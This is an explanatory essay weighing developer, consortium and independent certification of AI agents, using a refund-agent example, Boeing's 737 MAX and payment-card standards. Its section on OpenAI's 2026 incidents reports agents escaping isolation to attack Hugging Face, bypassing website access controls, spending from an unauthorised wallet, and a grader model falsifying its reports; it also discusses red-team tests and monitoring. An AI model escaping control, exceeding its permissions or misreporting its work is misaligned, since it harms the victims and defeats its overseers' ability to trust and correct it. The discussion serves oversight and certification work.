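# Who should certify AI agents: developers, industry consortia or independent bodies

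## What a certificate for an AI agent says, and who takes part

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as searching a database, running code or sending money. A certificate for an agent is a formal statement, issued after an assessment, that the agent meets stated requirements. Buyers have long relied on certificates for food safety and information security, but certificates for agents are new, and one of the first schemes dates from 2025. Demand for them grew in 2026. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) trace the calls for outside checks to a run of incidents in which agents broke into government data, swarmed into outside software repositories and leaked users' information.

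Who should certify AI agents is unsettled. The candidates are the developer's staff, an industry consortium, a commercial certifier whose standing depends on buyers and insurers, and state-approved independent bodies. Recent US laws and bills call the last of these independent verification organizations (IVOs).

The word "agent" is ambiguous, which affects what any certificate covers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures agents, distinguishes two terms in its *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board. It uses "AI agent" for the software component that selects and carries out actions towards a goal somebody else has set, and "agentic system" for that component together with its instructions, data, tools, permissions and human supervisors. A buyer could easily mistake a certificate for the component for one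 that covers the whole system, or the reverse.

### Certification, evaluation, audit and accreditation

Most of the vocabulary comes from older industries. ISO, the international standards organisation, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, define certification as third-party attestation, meaning an outsider's statement that something has met specified requirements. ISO (2025) reprints the definitions in a draft guide to certification schemes, ISO/IEC 17067, which has since moved to a final draft. Under these definitions, a developer that vouches for its own agent issues a "declaration", and "self-certification" is a contradiction in terms. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), which presents the work of an international working group, defines certification in much the same way and also requires an independent body. In debates about AI, people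 often use the word more loosely to include the developer's declaration. The looser sense is better for asking who should certify agents, because the strict one excludes developers by definition.

Evaluation means finding out how an agent behaves, usually by testing it. If testers put an agent through 1,000 conversations, their report covers only those conversations. Because a certificate applies to the whole agent, including how it behaves in untested conversations, somebody has to judge whether the evidence supports that broader claim. ISO calls this decision "the defining activity of conformity assessment". An audit is another way of gathering evidence, in which the auditor reads records, checks settings and interviews staff. Auditors sometimes make the certification decision themselves and sometimes pass their findings to a separate certifier.

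Accreditation is a formal finding that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. In Britain, for example, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service makes such findings. ISO allows an accreditation body to draw its authority from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of the certification scheme, so knowing that a certifier is accredited is of fairly little use to a buyer who doesn't know which body accredited it.

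### First, second and third parties

ISO classifies an assessment as first-, second- or third-party according to the interests of whoever carries it out. The first party is the organisation that provides the product, or a consultant who acts for it and under its control. The second party is someone with a user's interest in the product, typically a customer. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

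These categories don't fully match everyday ideas of independence. ISO counts consumer groups, and regulators who enforce product law for the public's benefit, as second parties, so a government agency that tested agents itself might not count as a third party. The definitions also don't depend on who pays, so a certifier funded entirely by fees from the companies it assesses can be a third party. Whether such a certifier is independent in a way that should matter to buyers is a separate and much harder question.

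### Six jobs

Certification involves at least six jobs, and different people can hold each of them.

Certifying an AI agent involves four tasks. The first is writing the criteria and the rules for granting a certificate, which is done by a body usually called the scheme owner. The second is testing the agent and collecting the other evidence. The third is deciding, on that evidence, whether to issue the certificate. The fourth is checking the certifier, through accreditation or by redoing a sample of its work. ISO suggests that the scheme owner can keep the details of these spot checks confidential, so that certifiers do not know which files will be rechecked.

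Someone pays for certification, and someone enforces it, which means at least withdrawing certificates and stopping companies from advertising ones they have lost. ISO advises putting these powers in a legally enforceable agreement, and notes that a certificate does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee. Most of a certificate's force has to come from outside the scheme, from customers who cancel, insurers who decline cover, or courts.

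"Internal", "consortium" and "independent" are best read as descriptions of who holds which job, and real schemes mix them. AIUC-1, AIUC's certificate for agents, is partly independent and partly industry-run. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, AIUC writes the criteria, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and approves the auditors, while an audit firm chosen by the vendor collects evidence and writes the report. Vendors also help write the standard. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent and holds the certificate, describes itself as a founding technical contributor.

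People disagree about how far the jobs should be kept separate. ISO's definitions let a certifier own the scheme it certifies against. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid that for IVOs. Under their principles, those who set rules do not apply them, those who apply rules do not police themselves, and those who pay do not control the assessment. Their design needs a designation body, a fund administrator, an arbitration authority and several other institutions, many of which do not yet exist. A scheme that combines jobs can start sooner, and testers who also write the criteria can quickly fix a bad one. But nobody outside is then well placed to notice when the criteria drift towards what is easy to pass. Two people who both favour "independent certification" may still disagree about which jobs to separate, if one is thinking of who decides and the other of who pays.

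### Four things a certificate can cover

A certificate also needs an object, and the AI market offers several that sound alike.

The most established type of certificate covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which it governs its AI. The standard for these systems, ISO/IEC 42001, was published in 2023 and applies to organisations that provide, develop or use AI. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets competence and impartiality requirements for the certifiers, and ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* describes it as a basis for accrediting them in Britain. Sample certificate wording in *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, from the audit firm Sensiba, names the management system "governing the organization's role as an AI provider", the company's platform, the location of its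 headquarters and a dated version of the list of controls it applies, but does not list the actions any agent may take.

Sellers blur the distinction between certifying a company and certifying its agent. Von Maltitz (2026), the chief executive of a company that sells voice agents, asks in *SA's first ISO-certified CX provider for AI* whether businesses can trust the AI that is speaking to their customers, and offers his company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as the answer. The certificate is evidence about the company's procedures, not about whether the voice agent gives a caller the right account balance. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes the same distinction, between certifying the process by which an entity governs its systems and examining the conduct of a particular system. The working group at the Schwartz Reisman Institute also complained that early drafts of AI management standards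 regulated how a company makes decisions without settling what the decisions should aim at, such as safety, efficiency or profit. There is still a reasonable case for certifying the organisation, because a good process can outlast any one version of an agent. The working group recommended combining management-system and product certification.

A second thing a certificate could cover is a model, the trained AI system on which many different products run. Much of the recent US legislation on outside assessment focuses on models and catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues accept that an assessor can examine a particular model version, but object to extending the finding to the developer, the model family or the brand. They point out that one model may both draft emails and screen job applicants, and that perhaps only the screening warrants an outside assessment.

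A person can also hold a certificate. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) launched an exam for people who build with the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools. Someone who passes has shown knowledge of the protocol but may still build agents carelessly. Personal certificates may matter more for the people who test agents. Kalkar and colleagues propose one for these evaluators and report that neither the criteria nor the institutions for it exist yet.

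The last of the four, the agent as deployed, is what customers use and is the hardest to certify. Its behaviour depends on the underlying model, its tools and permissions, and where and by whom it is used. If any of these change, the evidence may no longer apply. AIUC argues that assessing the model alone cannot establish whether a configured agent is under proper control. AIUC has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells an alternative to model-only assessment, but the argument holds up, since whether a model can empty an account depends on its access to the payment system.

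*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) defines an "operational envelope" within which an agent is certified to operate. The envelope includes the actions the agent may perform, the subject areas in which it may reason, the safety properties that must hold in every run, and the regulatory rules that bind its decisions. The certificate ties one version of the agent to the evidence gathered inside that envelope. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic model of agents that act through a user's accounts, treats certification as a single ceiling on expected risk. In practice, according to the paper, somebody must turn that ceiling into requirements an auditor can observe. Under its proposal, the requirements would be stricter for agents that take actions than for those that only handle information, and stricter still where an action is irreversible or financially material.

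### A customer-service agent that can issue refunds

In an invented example, an online shoe shop uses an agent to answer customers in its web chat. The agent looks up the order, applies the shop's returns policy and can refund up to $100 to the card the customer paid with. An employee handles larger refunds. The shop bought the agent from a vendor, and the vendor runs it on a model from a third company.

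Intercom's agent, Fin, serves more than 12,000 companies, each of which can write its own procedures and connect the agent to its own systems for tasks such as refunds. Anthropic features Fin as a customer of its Claude models, so the model's developer and the agent's seller are different firms. Intercom holds both an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate. Certifying each customer's deployment would require more than 12,000 assessments, while certifying only the product would cover thousands of configurations that no assessor has seen. A workable compromise is probably to certify the product within a fixed range of settings and treat any customer who goes outside that range as uncertified.

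For the shoe shop, a useful certificate would have to specify at least the following:

- the version of the agent, the version of the model, and the instructions and returns policy it follows
- the tools it can use (read an order, issue a refund) and those it cannot (change a delivery address, see full card numbers)
- the limits, say $100 per refund, one refund per order and $5,000 per day
- the setting: this shop's English-language web chat, and not its phone line
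- who approves larger refunds, and who can switch the agent off
- the edition of the criteria, what the testers tried and when, and which problems remain open
- what the assessors did not examine, and what that leaves uncertain
- an expiry date, and the changes that would require a new assessment sooner

Small omissions from this list can be expensive. If the certificate mentions only the $100 limit and the agent handles 2,000 conversations a day, a trick that works every time could cost the shop $200,000 in a day. The daily limit caps that loss at $5,000.

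AIUC works through a similar risk, an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The assessor first collects evidence that controls exist: the configuration that restricts the agent to approved tools, the transaction limits, the records of each tool call and, in some cases, human approval for sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. The report records what counted as a pass, what failed, what the company fixed and what risk remains. In AIUC's version, the institution that uses the agent, rather than the assessor or the vendor, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

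Each of the six jobs has several plausible holders here.

| Job | What it involves for the refund agent | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | Setting how many wrongful refunds in 1,000 attempts are too many | The vendor, a consortium of vendors and shops, a commercial certifier, a standards body, a regulator |
| Testing | Trying to talk the agent into refunds it should refuse; reading its logs | The vendor's staff, the shop, an outside laboratory or audit firm |
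| Deciding | Weighing the results and signing, or refusing to | A senior employee of the vendor, a consortium's certification office, a commercial certifier, a state-approved body |
| Checking the certifier | Reopening a sample of its files | The vendor's internal auditors, the consortium, an accreditation body, a state agency |
| Paying | Covering the cost of tests and staff | The vendor, the shop, an insurer, consortium dues, a compulsory fund |
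| Enforcing | Withdrawing the certificate, or making its loss costly | The scheme owner, the shop, an insurer, a regulator, a court |

Even the party labels can change in this case. When the shop tests the vendor's product before buying, it acts as a customer, which makes it a second party. Once it has written the returns procedure and set the refund limit, it has helped to make the agent being assessed, so its tests of the finished agent look more like first-party work.

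The shop's customers appear in the table only through a regulator or a court. The tests described so far check for refunds the agent should not have paid, so an agent that refused every legitimate claim would do very well on them. Only whoever writes the criteria can add a test for wrongful refusals.

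## The case for certification by the developer's own staff

Every serious developer tests its agents before selling them. Under internal certification, its employees also decide whether an agent meets the requirements and sign a statement that it does. The EU's AI Act lets the makers of many high-risk systems assess their own products this way, and six AI companies have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

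### What insiders can see and do

Supporters first point to the developer's access to the training data, the code and the logs of every run. For instance, before OpenAI's employees use a new model outside the company's research environment, testers replay records of past work from Codex, its coding assistant, to see how the model tends to behave. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞, describes this test. An outsider could run it only if OpenAI handed over records of its engineers at work.

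The developer's own staff can also keep up with frequent changes to an agent. Suppose the vendor of the shoe shop's refund agent changes its instructions every Monday, and an outside assessment takes three weeks. The certificate would always describe an agent the shop no longer uses. The vendor's own testers could try the same 1,000 ways of tricking the agent into a refund on each new version overnight, and hold back any version that fails.

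Internal testing also gives fewer people access to dangerous versions of a model. Testers may need a version with some safeguards turned off to measure how well the model can hack, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* confirms that the company tests models this way. Each outside laboratory that receives such a version is another place someone could steal it from.

Self-certification also keeps responsibility with the developer, which can't blame an outside certifier if the agent sends money to the wrong person. A senior employee who signs the certification has a reason to ask for another week of tests, provided that a wrong certification has consequences for the employee or the company.

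The companies with the most elaborate internal reviews don't argue that those reviews are enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, concedes that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules". He supports independent assessment, but wants federal standards for assessors' security and access to sensitive information. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, lists both internal and external oversight among the usual commitments. Internal certification on its own is easiest to defend for agents whose mistakes are small and reversible.

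### Giving an internal certifier some independence

The obvious objection is that the certifier's salary comes from sales of the agent. A certifier whose bonus is set by the head of sales has a strong reason to pass the agent. A separate reporting line, for example to the company's chief lawyer, weakens that reason, although the same company still pays everyone. A vendor with 30 employees may have nobody suitable for the certifier to report to.

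A certifier also needs the power to stop a release, but a company may give its internal experts only an advisory role. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks from its models, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards. Executives can approve or reject the recommendation, and a safety committee of the board oversees their decision.

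The board committee has more power. It can halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. The coalition cites testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested delays twice and had often asked for more data before a final review. This is decent evidence that the committee uses its power, but it is harder to know whether it would cancel a commercially important model rather than delay it.

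Developers can also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the shoe shop's agent, the main claim might be that wrongful refunds cannot exceed $5,000 a day. Supporting claims would be that the payment tool rejects any refund above $100, that it stops once the day's total reaches $5,000, and that the agent has no other way to access money. The evidence might be the tool's configuration, a log of 1,000 attempts to break the limits and a list of every password and key the agent holds. A reviewer looks for the weakest claim, which here is probably the last, since testers can block every route they know of and still miss one. The document gives board members something specific to dispute. It also records what the company believed on the day it signed, which could matter in court.

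OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It expects them to be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

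### A laboratory's release review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company moves a model from research to use by employees and then to public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

The reviewers check for different things as the model advances. During research, 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI does not yet trust a model to behave well and relies on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without internet access, behind three layers of barriers, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Before employees can use a model with access to the internet and the company's Slack and source code, testers check whether it evades security restrictions and whether monitors can detect this. Before public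 release, staff run further safety evaluations and review the alerts from employees' use. Outside parties also test the most capable models.

Under this system, OpenAI has delayed some models that weren't yet up to its standards, and GPT-6.1 Astra was one of them. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI's own assessors judged Astra to be the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which meant that it needed stronger safeguards. Assessors who cared only about the launch date would have had reason to choose a lower rating.

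One weakness of the review as certification is that OpenAI also writes the criteria. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company called its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. A company that can tighten its criteria in a few weeks can also loosen them that quickly. The review also covers only the model, so it doesn't test the shoe shop's refund limit.

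### A company catalogue

The consulting firm Accenture comes closer to certifying agents as products by grading those in its own catalogue, the Agent Gallery. *AI Governance*, part of the gallery's documentation, describes two scales. "Capability maturity", from 1 to 5, measures how autonomous an agent is and what role the user keeps, such as collaborator or observer. "Readiness", from L1 to L7, measures how far the agent has progressed towards demanding use. L4 is a pilot, L5 is production, and L7 is regulated use with a full audit trail. The readiness gates cover security, performance and how well the agent works with other systems. The security grade depends partly on whether the system detects malicious instructions hidden in the agent's input. The upper levels require evaluation on real-world data.

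A common scale lets customers compare agents, and the pilot level gives Accenture an option besides passing or rejecting a doubtful agent. Accenture also presents its certificate partly as preparation for outside audits, such as one against ISO/IEC 42001, because the evidence would already be on file.

Some of the claims are overstated or out of date, though. Accenture says the L7 audit trails "directly" satisfy the EU AI Act's requirements for technical documentation, but the Act also requires information about the system's design, data and risk management. Accenture's documentation also maps the grades to M-24-10, a US federal memo that the White House replaced in April 2025. An outside assessor would probably have objected to both.

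### Boeing and delegated certification

Aviation offers the best-documented case of employees certifying their employer's product. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work, and since 2009 a unit of Boeing employees has reviewed designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. Boeing paid these employees and, when it developed the 737 MAX, also selected them. The FAA kept the final decision on whether to certify the aircraft. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, gave the Senate a practical reason to delegate: the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

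Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control program called MCAS, acting on a false reading from a single sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016.

Several official inquiries found pressure on the delegated employees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported signs of it in October 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the delegated employees who answered had perceived possible undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee's final report (September 2020) also described a 2012 simulator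 test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Delegated employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone at Boeing told the FAA. The Inspector General concluded in February 2021 that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure its members' independence.

In January 2020, an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary judged delegation an appropriate and effective tool, although others blamed it. The FAA, the independent party, also did badly. House investigators found that its managers had overruled their own engineers on safety questions and sided with Boeing.

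In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress kept delegation but tried to protect the employees who do the certification work. The Act requires the FAA to approve each of these employees, forbids supervisors to interfere with them and protects their direct contact with FAA staff. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certification of certain critical features. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganised certification unit left fewer openings for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against employees through pay and furlough rankings. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft.

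An AI developer's internal certifiers generally have less protection than Boeing's had even before the crashes. Boeing's delegates acted for a regulator, which could take the work back. A tester at an agent vendor usually has no such regulator to call. But a bad refund costs $100, so a shop might reasonably accept more pressure on testers than anyone should accept in aviation.

### What OpenAI caught and missed in 2026

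The incidents OpenAI has published are the closest thing to a test of internal review at an AI company. Most involve models in training or evaluation, so they are only indirect evidence about finished products.

OpenAI's best catch came on 20 September, when an agent on a training task exploited a configuration error in the system that translates internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job about two and a half hours after that. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a system that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

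In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had been writing files to an internal service for software packages and using it as a message board, and the same service gave them a route to the internet. The service failed on 4 July, and staff opened a security response the next day. But OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. That account appears in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks and broke its own policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

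A release review probably would not have prevented this, because the main cause was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models rated "High", but during development only for those rated "Critical". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models released outside the company but only some internal uses.

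Staff also found many of the smaller incidents late. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had listed 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June, and had discovered or disclosed most of them months afterwards. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on 26 June, an agent spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use, and OpenAI didn't find out until September. Both agents had questioned in their written reasoning whether to go ahead, so the evidence was in the logs. Insiders have the best view of those logs, but nobody acted on the evidence for months.

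Testing every build produces more results than people can read, so developers use other AI models as graders. In the hospital case, the grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the intrusion. On 6 October a different grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings in an evaluation. A developer can run thousands of tests a night and still learn little if its graders miss cheating or falsify their reports.

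Disclosure is a separate weakness. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced voluntary reports in September, starting with six. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, but the internal Safety Advisory Group, which also advises on safeguards, settles disagreements about what to publish. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026), the state claims the company disclosed only 28 incidents. If those figures are right, the public record covers about a third of the total.

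Outside reviewers later found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### Would an outsider have done better?

Defenders of internal review can reply that an outside certifier might have missed the same things. A certifier hired to assess a finished product would have had no reason to open the training logs from June, and would probably never have seen the research model that attacked Hugging Face. It would also have needed AI graders to review so much material. The FAA, a well-established outside authority with legal powers, still approved the 737 MAX.

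OpenAI's experience supports internal certification as far as detection goes. Its staff once took months to find incidents but later found one in 15 minutes, and they could rebuild the monitoring themselves, which few outsiders could have done. But they did so after an attack that, by OpenAI's own account, the victim had to report. Staff had nearly all the access that the case for internal certification relies on, and they still did not look in the right place early enough.

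The reply is weaker on what happens after someone finds a problem. An outside certifier with the right to publish could report a failure even if managers preferred to wait, whereas an employee who disagrees with the Safety Advisory Group has to accept its decision or become a whistleblower. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces that evaluators from four outside organisations will work inside the company, under rules that cover publication and disputes.

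## The case for certification by an industry consortium

An industry consortium is an organisation that companies fund and govern together. If one certified AI agents, its members would agree on the criteria, and its staff or approved assessors would grant the certificates. A vendor could no longer loosen the criteria just before a launch without its competitors' consent.

### What companies gain by acting together

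The best argument for a consortium is that companies can learn from each other's failures. Suppose a customer finds that pasting a fake courier notice into a shoe shop's chat makes the agent refund an order twice. The shop's vendor fixes the flaw, but 20 other vendors sell similar agents, some built on the same model, and each may discover the flaw only after losing money to it. In a consortium, the first vendor could report the flaw and the consortium could add it to every vendor's tests. A regulator could also collect such reports, but companies may be slower to report flaws to a body that can fine them.

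The largest AI developers already exchange information like this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded in 2023. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share flaws in their models, threats from attackers and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and the Forum had used the arrangement to develop test data. The update gives no figures for how many flaws members reported or fixed, so it's hard to tell how much the sharing has improved safety.

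Shared requirements also save work. A vendor with 40 business customers might spend two days a year on each one's security questionnaire, or 80 days in total. If a common certificate took 15 days and replaced most of the questionnaires, even a fairly demanding assessment would save the vendor weeks of work. Common tests would also help buyers compare products. The Frontier Model Forum blames a lack of technical standards for differences in how outside assessors design their studies, and these differences make the results hard to compare.

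Consortia can often act faster than legislatures. The EU took three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. The Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects, launched its Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and within three months the new body had seven working groups on subjects such as security and agents that make purchases. But starting a working group is easier than agreeing on requirements. The Frontier Model Forum took 20 months from its launch to reach an information-sharing agreement, and that agreement doesn't oblige anyone to pass a test.

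Companies also have a selfish reason to police each other, because the public may blame a whole industry for one firm's accident. *Responsible Care*, a study of the chemical industry's safety programme (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004), quotes Jean Bélanger, the head of Canada's chemical trade association, who feared that after a paint company's mistake "we will all be tarred by the same brush". Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. After the incidents of 2026, AI developers have a similar motive.

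### Why it matters whether sellers or buyers are in charge

Sellers of agents want certification that reassures customers and that their own products can pass. Buyers want to avoid losses and compare products, and they don't mind if half the products on the market fail. A consortium's voting rules therefore affect how strict its criteria are.

Suppose nine vendors must set a limit on wrongful refunds. Testers have found that the best vendor's agent pays out on 1 in 1,000 attempts to trick it, the next on 2, and so on up to 9. Each vendor prefers a limit equal to its own rate, which it can pass and its worse rivals can't. A majority vote would settle on 5. If every vendor had a veto, the limit would probably end up at 9, and buyers would learn almost nothing from the certificate. If four shops joined and voted for the lowest limit on offer, a majority of the 13 would settle on 3.

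Buyers can also choose the wrong tests. Because vendors run the tests, buyers may demand expensive ones that prevent few losses. A shop also has little reason to vote for a test of wrongful refusals, and the customers who would want one rarely sit on the committee.

Some bodies, such as AIUC, are hard to classify. Security leaders from large companies advise on its standard, AIUC-1, but AIUC owns the standard, so buyers can influence it but don't control it.

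### What today's bodies do

None of the three best-known industry bodies in this area tests agents and certifies them itself.

| Body | Main work | Certificates | Who votes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | Writes security controls and runs a public registry | Gives badges to AI services; lists certificates from others | Its board governs; volunteers help draft | Corporate members and users of its services |
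| Frontier Model Forum | Shares information, publishes guidance and funds research | None | Representatives of its member companies | The same companies |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Hosts specifications and software for agents | An exam for people | Mainly its eight top-tier members | Members, on a scale of dues |

The Cloud Security Alliance comes closest to certification. Buyers can use its STAR registry to look up the security practices of cloud and AI providers. A provider can get a Level 1 listing by answering a questionnaire about its own controls, with no outside audit, according to the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. To get an extra badge, the provider has an automated system grade its answers. Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025) reports that when the Alliance introduced this grading for cloud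 providers, members could submit as often as they liked and non-members could resubmit up to ten times. Since the provider gets a score for each question, it could raise its grade by rewriting its answers without changing its controls.

Level 2 requires an outside assessment. When it launched in November 2025, a provider needed both the graded questionnaire and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to qualify. The Alliance has since added routes that build on other security assessments and don't require the ISO certificate.

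These levels cover a company's AI services and controls, so a buyer would learn little from them about the shoe shop's $100 refund limit. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) began letting companies on the registry display an AIUC-1 certificate, which does concern agents. AIUC still decides whether to certify a company, and the Alliance contributes to the AIUC-1 standard, so buyers shouldn't count the listing as a second opinion.

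The Alliance may eventually write criteria for agents itself. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, its chief executive, Jim Reavis (2026), sketches six levels of autonomy, from systems that only give advice to ones that set their own goals. The shoe shop's agent would be at Level 3 because it acts alone within fixed limits and passes larger refunds to a person. Reavis wants software to enforce such limits, since a written policy won't stop an agent that has access it shouldn't have. He offers the scale as a draft and says he is unsure whether it's worth developing.

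The Frontier Model Forum represents companies that sell AI. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists one executive from each on the board. Its revenue was about $3 million in the 2025 financial year, which wouldn't pay for much testing. The Forum published a brief on security practices for agents in June 2026 and has helped to fund outside research on evaluating agents. According to its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, so it has no formal role in telling governments when a member's agent escapes.

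The Agentic AI Foundation includes both sellers and buyers of AI agents. It hosts the Model Context Protocol and other specifications that let agents use tools and communicate. Software can be tested against such a specification, but an agent that follows the protocol perfectly may still send a refund to a thief. American Express and JPMorgan Chase are members, and Shopify chairs the working group on agents that shop and pay. But buyers have fewer votes than their presence suggests. David Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, reports that the technical committee has one representative from each of the eight Platinum members. Consumer Reports, which tests products for the public, joined in a free, non-voting tier.

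### Payment cards: a standard with money behind it

Payment-card security shows how strong an industry scheme can be. In the early 2000s, Visa, Mastercard and the other card companies each had their own security rules for shops. In 2004 they merged these into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in 2006 five of them founded a council to maintain it. Among other things, the standard requires any business that handles card numbers to encrypt the numbers when sending them over public networks, restrict who can see them and test its defences.

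The council writes the standard and approves the assessors. A large shop usually hires one of them each year, while most small shops fill in a questionnaire about themselves. The results go to the bank that processes the shop's card payments. If the shop doesn't meet the standard, the card company can fine the bank, whose contract lets it pass the fine on to the shop. The bank can also stop processing the shop's payments, which for most shops would be worse than any fine.

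This pressure got companies to take part. In December 2006, Visa announced that it would fine banks $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not shown compliance. Visa reported that 77% of the largest US merchants had shown compliance by the end of 2007, up from 12% in early 2006. Nevada later wrote the standard into state law.

The effect on security is less clear. Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor, passed its assessment in April 2008 and then lost about 130 million card numbers to hackers. Target passed in September 2013, two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers. Visa's head of risk said in 2009 that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of a breach. That is weaker evidence for the standard than it sounds, because investigators who arrive after a theft can nearly always find a requirement the victim had let slip. Verizon,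 which assesses firms against the standard, found that only 27.9% of the organisations it checked in 2019 had stayed fully compliant between annual assessments. An AI agent whose instructions change every week would probably fall out of compliance faster.

Like buyers, the card companies had an incentive to be strict. They wanted less fraud on their networks, and retailers bore most of the cost of the rules, which they complained about for years. The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be a payment network or a large software marketplace that refused to connect uncertified agents.

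### Responsible Care: a code without penalties

The chemical industry tried a gentler approach after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Chemical companies in Canada and then the United States adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management practices. The US trade association made it a condition of membership, but for years didn't require outside checks or have real penalties for members that ignored it.

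In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions that US plants must report to the government to compare members with non-members across 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, allowing for the size of each plant and what it made. Pollution fell across the industry, but members improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

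A later paper, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), discusses two reasons members might do worse. One is adverse selection, in which the firms with the most to hide are the keenest to join. The other is free riding, in which a member benefits from the group's reputation without doing the work. Companies that choose to join may also differ from others in ways that emissions data don't capture, so the comparison can't prove that membership itself slowed any company's progress. It does make it hard to argue that the programme was reducing pollution. The record on accidents is better, and members' plants seem to have had fewer in the early years than comparable plants outside the programme.

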